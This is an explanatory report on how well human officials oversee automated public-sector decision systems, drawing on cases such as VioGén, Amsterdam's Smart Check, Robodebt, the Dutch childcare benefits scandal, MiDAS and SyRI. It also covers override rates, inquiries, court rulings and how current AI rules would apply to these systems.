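Spanish police use VioGén to estimate how likely a woman is to suffer further violence from a partner or former partner. When a woman makes a complaint, an officer fills in a set questionnaire, and the system produces a risk level that affects how much protection she gets. Police are trained to overrule the score if the evidence suggests a different level of risk, but officials say police accept it about 95% of the time, according to a New York Times investigation carried by The Star, *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

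Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit by an organisation that studies the social effects of algorithms, gives the same figure. In a text that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Eticas adds that officers raise the score less often when they feel overworked. Spain's interior ministry objected that the audit relied on 31 interviews, although police had carried out more than five million assessments. The objection is fair, but the ministry had refused Eticas access to the records that would have allowed a better study.

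The New York Times also looked at 98 killings that judges had reviewed. In 55 of them, VioGén had rated the woman at negligible or low risk. This doesn't prove that officers should have overruled those scores. Killings are rare, and if most women receive low scores, some of those killed will come from that group even when the system works reasonably well. Whether officers should have overruled the scores depends on whether they had evidence of greater danger at the time.

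According to the ministry's figures on repeat violence, about 8% of women with a negligible score and 14% with a low score reported further harm, so an officer could not assume that a woman with a negligible score was safe.

Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that "we don't have good answers" on how police use the tool. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports that the ministry has rarely let academics see the data, which makes it hard to find better answers.

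### Amsterdam stops its own pilot

Amsterdam tried harder than most cities to build a fair system. Its Smart Check model used 15 facts about each welfare applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, to flag applications for investigation. It didn't use gender, nationality or age.

The human checks were unusually thorough. According to Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the tool, one official checked whether a flagged application was worth investigating, a second investigated it and a third made the decision. Staff could also refer applications that the model hadn't flagged. The city planned training and written instructions to guard against automation bias.

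An early test of Amsterdam's welfare fraud model in 2022 showed that it wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones. The city adjusted the weights in the training data, and the difference nearly disappeared. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that the model, when tried on new applications in 2023, was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than foreigners, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also increased the number of investigations, which it was supposed to reduce, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one.

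In November 2023 the city official responsible for welfare ended the pilot. No caseworker could have seen these problems in a single file. The city found them because investigators recorded which flags were groundless, somebody compared the results by group, and an official with the power to stop the system looked at the comparison.

Accounts of the pilot differ on whether caseworkers still did their own first check of applications. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes a caseworker reviewing each application at the same time as the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first check, so the city couldn't compare the two. The register entry fits Lighthouse's account better. If that account is right, the finding that the model was no better than people rests on a comparison with earlier applications,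 which may have differed from those in the pilot.

Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers, although its analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that this was also a choice to accept bias. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

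### The Home Office and DWP

The UK Home Office uses Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a tool that recommends next steps for officials to consider in a case. The department told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) that the tool applies "business rules" that include or exclude certain conditions. This sounds more like written rules than machine learning, though campaigners call it AI. The difference matters little for oversight, because officials can approve either kind of recommendation without properly reviewing it.

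Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that training materials mention recommendations about deportation, bail conditions and the residence scheme for EU citizens. The charity needed a year of information requests to learn this much. It also found that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Both differences make it easier to accept a recommendation, but they don't show how often officials do so.

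The department won't say exactly which actions the tool recommends, because it fears migrants would submit false information to get a better result. That might justify hiding the rules, but a yearly count of accepted and rejected recommendations probably wouldn't help anyone cheat.

In August 2025 Privacy International complained to the Information Commissioner's Office about Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) and a second tool used in the electronic monitoring of migrants. Its *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* alleges that officials don't review the tools' recommendations adequately and that migrants aren't told enough to challenge them.

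When DWP's Advances model sends caseworkers a request, they don't know that it came from a model. If they refuse flagged requests much more often than the others DWP mixes in, the model's flags probably reflect something that caseworkers recognise independently. A high acceptance rate for IPIC's recommendations would be much harder to interpret, because Home Office officials see the recommendation before they decide.

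DWP's comparison still has limits, because caseworkers may share the model's errors or assume that any request sent for review is suspicious.

### Why some offices correct the system and others don't

Staff in Allegheny could hear what the caller said and look up the family's full records. When the model's inputs were wrongly set to zero, staff could often find the true history in those records. The teams in the randomised trial also had information that the model lacked, such as the details of the new allegation. An official who sees only a recommendation and the data behind it has much less to check the recommendation against.

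Caseworkers also need time to use the information they have. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that having time to inspect the records helped in Allegheny. In the trial, about five people discussed each report, usually the next weekday morning. Polish advisers met jobseekers in person and must often have known more than the form could record, but they had too many people to see.

Caseworkers can still override AI scores often when they need a supervisor's approval. Allegheny required approval, yet staff left about a third of calls marked for mandatory investigation uninvestigated, so supervisors must often have agreed. In Poland, the written rules allowed overrides, but some managers did not. How managers respond to override requests seems to matter more than whether staff have to ask. Requiring staff to explain overrides, as at the Home Office, may do more harm in an office with targets and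 a backlog.

None of these studies measured who gets blamed for a mistake, so any account of how blame affects decisions is partly guesswork. A Spanish officer can blame the system for a score they accepted, but not for one they changed. Hotline staff in Allegheny risked similar blame whenever they declined to investigate a high-scoring family, yet they did so regularly. Sharing the decision with a supervisor may have made that easier, and deciding in a team may have had the same effect in the trial.

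Experience could also affect how many errors staff catch. Allegheny's staff had learned to screen calls before the score was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired afterwards, who have never worked without it, would catch as many errors. We can't tell from the data, which end in 2017.

### How to read a low override rate

VioGén's acceptance rate is consistent with either excellent or poor oversight. If a risk tool is right in 95% of cases, perfect overseers would override it 5% of the time. If it is right in only 80% of cases, overseers who change 5% of its outputs would miss at least three-quarters of the errors.

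Other records could help to tell them apart:

- Override rates on busy and quiet days. If overrides fall when staff are busy but the cases are similar, staff are probably checking less. Eticas' claim about overworked officers is evidence of this kind, though it needs a much larger sample.
- Override rates for outputs that later turn out to have been faulty. Allegheny's software error made this comparison possible.
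- Logs of what staff opened before they accepted an output, and for how long.
- Changes to the answers in a questionnaire just before or after the system produces a score, which may be overrides in disguise.
- Fresh decisions on a random sample of cases by people who can't see the score.

Outcomes can also help show whether staff were right to change a score, but they can mislead. If an officer raises a woman's score and she comes to no further harm, the police may have protected her, or she may never have been in danger. So a low rate of harm among people whose scores staff raised doesn't prove that raising them was a mistake.

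Letting outsiders test the model also helps. In *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), a study of the Polish system, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska point out that restricted access often makes it impossible to know whether the statistics are sound. Nobody can say how often staff should overrule a tool without knowing its error rate.

### Summaries and drafts

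Much less is known about how caseworkers use language models that summarise files or draft decisions. These tools often produce no score or recommendation that an official can plainly accept or reject, so an agency can't calculate a simple override rate. It could compare each draft with the final version, but a light edit might mean either that the draft was good or that nobody read it properly.

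Comparing the model's draft with the final decision can't reveal what the model left out, because the two will match if the caseworker never opens the file. To find an omission, somebody would have to read the original file without the summary and decide the case again. An agency must first know which cases involved a language model, which Veterans Affairs couldn't tell from its medical records.

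### What these records show about cause

Allegheny's figures are compatible with two explanations. Staff may have noticed that a score looked wrong and corrected for it. Or they may have decided from the call and paid little attention to the score, so a wrong one did no harm. Staff clearly didn't ignore the tool altogether. After they began using it, they investigated 71% of the calls that deserved a mandatory label, up from 58%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. But that change doesn't show what they were thinking when a particular score was wrong.

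The fault didn't affect families at random. A false zero changed nothing for a family with no history, so the families scored too low were probably those with longer records. Those records alone may have made their calls sound more serious.

Comparing countries is even harder because Allegheny and Poland differed in workload, management, type of decision and model quality. The conditions that seem to help staff correct a system are therefore reasonable hypotheses. An agency could test one by, for example, giving a random half of its teams more time per case.

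Vaccaro and colleagues found that in experiments, people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were the stronger of the two. Grimon and Mills consider their field result consistent with this, because their teams had information the model lacked. The experimental and field results on discrimination look less alike. In the European Commission's experiment, recruiters and bankers followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one, whereas Allegheny's hotline staff made less unequal decisions than their tool would have. But participants in the experiment earned more by picking applicants who had done well, while the hotline staff had to decide whether to send an investigator to a family's home.

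## Public inquiries and court cases on automated decisions

A public inquiry can question officials under oath and read their emails, whereas researchers had to guess what Allegheny's hotline staff were thinking. The Royal Commission on Australia's Robodebt scheme heard 115 witnesses and received more than 958,000 documents from the government. No inventory or experiment provides nearly as much detail about how human checks disappeared from routine benefit decisions.

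### Robodebt's averaging rule

Robodebt was a scheme to recover benefits from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Department of Human Services compared the income people had declared each fortnight with the pay their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures didn't match and the person didn't explain why, software spread the employer's figure evenly across the period it covered. Wherever that average was too high for the benefit the person had received, the department demanded money back.

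Australian law bases these benefits on what someone earned in each fortnight, so averaging works only for people with steady pay. In an invented example, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the other half. The software averages her A$26,000 over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, she appears to have received A$450 too much in each of 13 fortnights. She gets a bill for A$5,850, plus a 10% penalty, although she owes nothing.

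The department had compared the same records for years, but files with a mismatch used to go to a compliance officer, who checked them, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for more precise pay details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. At its launch in September 2016, the online version of Robodebt sent 20,000 letters a week.

Recipients of the letters had to go online to disprove the employer's figure, for periods up to five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Officials left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

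About 60% of people in the 2015 pilots didn't respond, and failing to respond led to income averaging. By late January 2017, the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with. The commission found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" in this phase, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023).

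The department had evidence from the start that averaging was unreliable. In 2014 it found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff had worked out by hand (Attorney-General's Department, *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report*, 2023). Some of the differences may have been small, so this doesn't mean that 95% of people owed nothing. In 2017 the department disclosed that about 80% of its initial letters had ended in a debt, and critics called the other 20% the error rate. That figure was too low, because the 80% included debts that averaging had created.

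The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion.

Involving staff didn't fix the problem, because an officer who applies the wrong formula gets the same wrong answer as the software. Before the online system was ready, employees ran a manual version that also used averaging when people didn't reply. In 2017, after months of bad publicity, the minister required a manual step before the system calculated an averaged debt. These manual stages probably explain why the European Data Protection Supervisor describes staff as formally responsible for checking notices, while the commission found no meaningful intervention in the online phase.

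### Why the warnings about Robodebt failed

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised in 2014 that averaged debts might not comply with the law. Officials at Human Services then removed any mention of averaging from the proposal that went to Cabinet. The proposal stated that the method of assessing income wouldn't change. Scott Morrison, the social services minister at the time, had earlier signed a document saying that the law would need to change. The commission found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask why the final proposal said otherwise. Morrison rejected the findings against him.

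Staff who handled the files also saw the problem. In early 2016, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisor and an internal help desk that the process didn't gather enough information to calculate a debt properly. A year later she wrote to the head of the department. The commission found that the head failed to engage with her concerns. By then the media had published many stories about wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, had explained the flaw to the minister.

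The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began examining the scheme in early 2017. Social Services at first withheld its 2014 legal advice. When the Ombudsman's office pressed for it, officials handed it over but falsely said that Human Services had since changed the process to address the lawyers' concerns. The Ombudsman decided not to question the scheme's legality in his report, and concluded that the system raised accurate debts "based on the available information". Ministers and officials then cited the report against the scheme's critics.

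I think the Ombudsman deserves some of the blame, because he had both pieces of legal advice and could see that they conflicted. But an oversight body that relies on an agency to explain its own system is easy to mislead.

People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and several of its members ruled that averaged income can't prove a debt by itself. If Human Services disagreed, it should have referred those decisions to Social Services for a possible appeal. Instead, it corrected the individual debts as the tribunal directed and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so people with the same complaint were unlikely to know that others had won.

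Two Federal Court cases changed the government's position. In the first, the department recalculated Madeleine Masterton's debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. But the case prompted the department to consult the Solicitor-General, who advised in September 2019 that averaged pay couldn't establish a debt without evidence that the person's income had been steady. In November, five years after the first legal warning, the government settled the second case, Deanna Amato's, and the court made a declaration similar to his advice.

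### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Software played a smaller part in the Netherlands, where the tax authority wrongly pursued parents who claimed childcare benefit. Families received the benefit in advance and had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. If they couldn't prove they had paid their full share, even because of a missing receipt, the authority could reclaim the whole year's benefit. This was sometimes tens of thousands of euros and could ruin a family financially.

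From 2013 the authority also used a self-learning model to score applications for risk. The model used whether the applicant had Dutch nationality as an indicator, and the Dutch data protection authority ruled this discriminatory in 2020. An official reviewed the highest-scoring applications but, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), received no information about why they had scored high.

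The Dutch authority kept a person in the process but gave that person little basis for a decision. It also interpreted a rule as requiring officials to reclaim everything, even when they thought a missing receipt was trivial.

Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and the government has since recognised roughly 40,000 victims. An error rate is hard to give because many of the debts were correct under the harsh rule the authority applied.

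In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of more than 200 families in one fraud investigation. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, advised the same year that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but her superiors didn't follow the advice. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept pressing ministers for documents. Journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws also investigated.

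In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, the tax authority, the administrative courts, and parliament itself for passing such an unforgiving law. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, had upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years, until October 2019. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

Appeals failed for different reasons in the two countries. Australian tribunal members recognised the flaw but could correct only the case before them. The Dutch Council of State could have softened the rule for everyone but for years chose not to.

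### Michigan's MiDAS system

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether claimants had committed fraud. The system compared their claims with employers' wage records. Like Robodebt, it could spread someone's pay evenly over weeks in which they hadn't worked.

Staff used to investigate such mismatches and judge whether the claimant had lied or made an honest mistake. MiDAS instead sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant no longer checked. If nobody answered in time, the system could automatically issue a finding of fraud, and the state could demand repayment plus a penalty of four times the amount.

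MiDAS ran without human backup until 7 August 2015 and reopened cases from as far back as 2007. The agency has acknowledged falsely accusing about 20,000 people in this period, according to Government Technology. A state review found that 93% of the automatic fraud findings it examined were wrong. Michigan Public (2016) reports that Sander Levin, a member of Congress, then demanded a review of every case.

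The agency also reviewed about 28,000 cases in which people had played some part. By early May 2017, it had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The two error rates are among the few figures that compare decisions made with and without a person at the same agency. They suggest that human involvement helped, although the two groups may have contained different kinds of case. But even with a person involved, the agency was wrong almost half the time when it accused someone of fraud. If that rate held for all 28,000 cases, about 13,300 more accusations were wrong. Bridge Michigan puts the number of people wrongly flagged at 40,000, which presumably includes both groups.

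The agency had strong financial reasons to automate. After the 2008 recession, it owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

Many claimants lost their chance to appeal because they found out about the fraud accusation only when the state took money from their wages or tax refund. State auditors were examining the agency, but mostly criticised things other than the accuracy of its decisions. In April 2016 they told it to explain fraud accusations more clearly, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). In January 2017 they pressed it to pursue employers who owed it money, in what the Associated Press (2017) reports was at least the fifth critical audit since 2011.

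Lawyers for claimants sued in federal court in 2015, and local television reporters kept finding innocent people whom the system had fined. That autumn the agency said its employees would start double-checking the system's findings.

### How a Dutch court stopped SyRI

A Dutch court stopped an entire fraud-detection system, whereas judges in Australia and Michigan mostly dealt with debts and accusations that already existed. The system, SyRI (from the Dutch for "system risk indication"), let authorities combine records on benefits, taxes and other matters to identify people worth investigating. Civil liberties groups sued the state without having to find anyone SyRI had wrongly flagged.

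On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court held that the law behind SyRI breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The court accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud. But the state hadn't disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so neither the judges nor anyone the model flagged could check how it worked.

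A flag from SyRI led at most to an investigation, and officials made any decision that followed. The court still found that being flagged significantly affected someone's private life. It left open whether a flag was an automated decision under the GDPR. The EU's Court of Justice later answered a similar question in the SCHUFA case.

The court declared the SyRI legislation non-binding, as the Dutch headnote shows (in Dommering's 2020 legal commentary, *Annotatie NJ 2020/386*). The American Society of International Law describes the judgment as an order to stop using SyRI, which was its practical effect because SyRI had no other legal basis and the government didn't appeal.

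Because the case challenged SyRI as a whole, the court could consider evidence that would rarely come up in one person's benefit appeal. Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, warned in a brief to the court that SyRI particularly threatened the rights of the poorest. The ruling also protected people who would never have known that SyRI had flagged them, but it did not restore anyone's benefits.

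Amato's case in Australia concerned one woman's debt, but the court's declaration rested on reasoning that applied to hundreds of thousands of others. Shortly before the settlement, the government announced that it would no longer rely on income averaging alone. The tribunal's earlier rulings used similar reasoning but had no such effect, because officials could ignore them outside the individual case.

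Parliament can also undo the effect of a ruling against a law by passing another one. In 2024 the Dutch parliament approved new rules for data sharing between authorities, which critics called "Super SyRI".

More recently, the EU's Court of Justice made individual decisions easier to challenge. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used their data to reach the result. If the company claims that this would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator must weigh that claim against the customer's right to an explanation. The same right applies when a public agency makes a solely automated decision. Such an explanation would have helped people with Robodebts, whose notices didn't explain the calculation, but it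 would have been less use to the Dutch parents, whose main problem was the rule itself.

### Compensation and reform by late 2026

Robodebt's victims settled a class action in 2020 for A$112 million, on top of the refunds. In September 2025 the Australian government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval. Michigan paid $20 million in 2022 to settle a class action over MiDAS, and that year it chose a contractor to replace the system. The Dutch government offered each recognised victim at least €30,000 and cancelled many of their debts, but in 2025 it was still processing claims for further losses.

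The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, under which people would have a clear way to seek review and agencies would publish their business rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. It also recommended that a new or existing body audit automated systems, that department heads have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and that the tribunal publish important first-level decisions. The government accepted the recommendations, some only in principle.

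A new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024, but the framework for automated decisions is still not in place. Public consultation ended in January 2025. In 2026 the government chose the Attorney-General to lead the work, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), in the Vietnamese newspaper Tin Tức, reports that by 5 November the government still hadn't said when it would publish a draft. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, had introduced her own bill in September, and it was still before the lower house.

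Australia has introduced a tool with one of Robodebt's faults. Since November 2025, assessors have had to use the Integrated Assessment Tool when deciding how much home care an older person needs. The assessor collects the information, but the tool sets the funding level and can't be overridden. The health department had received 834 requests for internal review when a Senate inquiry looked into the tool. Without the total number of assessments, that figure can't show how often the tool is wrong. The Senate has passed a bill to give assessors the final say, but the lower house had not passed it when iTnews reported on it.

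Another 2026 bill would let computers make decisions that involve judgment or discretion in Australia's disability insurance scheme. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, warned that such decisions would be harder to review.

In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Terry Carney, one of the tribunal members who ruled against averaging, argues that the reforms protect individual rights better and may help with harm that affects many people at once, but do little about the political and structural causes. Robodebt supports his view, since the government had promised A$1.7 billion in savings from the package that included it, and officials were afraid to tell ministers that the savings depended on an unlawful method.

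Dutch reforms went further in changing the rule itself. From 2020 the tax authority could depart from it in cases of hardship, and later changes linked repayment to the part of the bill that parents hadn't paid. The government also opened a public register of algorithms in 2022. A larger plan to pay childcare providers directly, which would spare parents most repayment claims, has been delayed several times, and in 2025 the target was 2029. A second parliamentary inquiry warned in 2024 that the state could crush people in the same way again.

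Fixing one kind of error can make another more likely. According to Bridge Michigan, a state audit found that the unemployment agency removed fraud controls from MiDAS during the pandemic.

### Would today's AI rules cover the old systems?

The table applies current definitions to the systems as they operated at the time, as if the rules had covered the agencies that ran them. The resulting classifications are interpretations, since no court has ruled on the question.

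| System | US federal AI rules | EU AI Act | GDPR Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt's online phase | No | Probably not | Yes |
| MiDAS's automatic fraud findings | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Dutch childcare risk model | Yes, and high-impact if officials relied on the score enough | Yes, as a high-risk system | Possibly, depending on what the reviewing official did |
| SyRI | Unclear | Unclear | The Hague court left this open |

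Robodebt and the automatic part of MiDAS applied rules written by people, and the US memorandum M-25-21 doesn't count such systems as AI. The memorandum also binds only federal agencies, so it wouldn't have applied to Michigan's agency, because states run unemployment insurance.

The EU's AI Act covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes those that only carry out rules defined by people. Some complex rule-based programs that reason from stored expert knowledge might still count. A program that divides someone's pay by the number of fortnights, as Robodebt did, almost certainly doesn't count. The Royal Commission described Robodebt as having "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. England's formula for A-level grades in 2020 would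 probably fall outside the Act for the same reason.

SyRI is harder to classify because the state never revealed how its model worked. If an agency keeps its method secret, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the AI rules apply.

The GDPR covers more of these failures because Article 22 applies whatever software was used. An automatic debt notice would have needed a specific legal basis, and no law allowed Robodebt's averaging. But an agency could have argued that the later manual step took its decisions outside Article 22. The claimant would then have had to show that the officer had no real influence on the decision.

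Australia could avoid this gap if it regulates automation in general. Its information commissioner wants agencies to disclose every kind of automated decision, from simple calculators to machine learning. Only four of the 23 agencies her office reviewed in October 2025 disclosed that they automate decisions, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. One of the others said publicly that it didn't use AI without human oversight, although its online portal calculated fees automatically. The statement may well have been true, because a fee calculator isn't AI.

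No definition of AI would have covered the Dutch all-or-nothing rule, because officials could have applied it with pen and paper. Robodebt ended because of the ordinary legal principle that the government has to prove that someone owes it money.

### Which cases get an inquiry

Governments hold inquiries into disasters. An office that dropped a bad formula after a caseworker complained would never attract a Royal Commission, and its records would probably contain little about why the check had worked. We therefore can't use these three scandals to estimate how often human oversight fails in routine decisions, even though each harmed at least tens of thousands of people.

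These inquiries and court cases also can't show that the features the agencies share caused the failures. All three agencies were under pressure to save money or catch fraud, and all three made claimants prove their innocence. Plenty of benefits offices work under similar pressure without a scandal, and researchers would have to study those offices just as closely to learn what protects them.

Even the comparison with the earlier manual reviews is incomplete. The finding that 95% of averaged debts were wrong depends on the amounts that staff calculated by hand being correct. Compliance officers were very probably more accurate than Robodebt, because they had phoned people and checked with employers. But the commission was investigating Robodebt, and the published overview gives no error rate for the 20,000 files that officers had reviewed each year.
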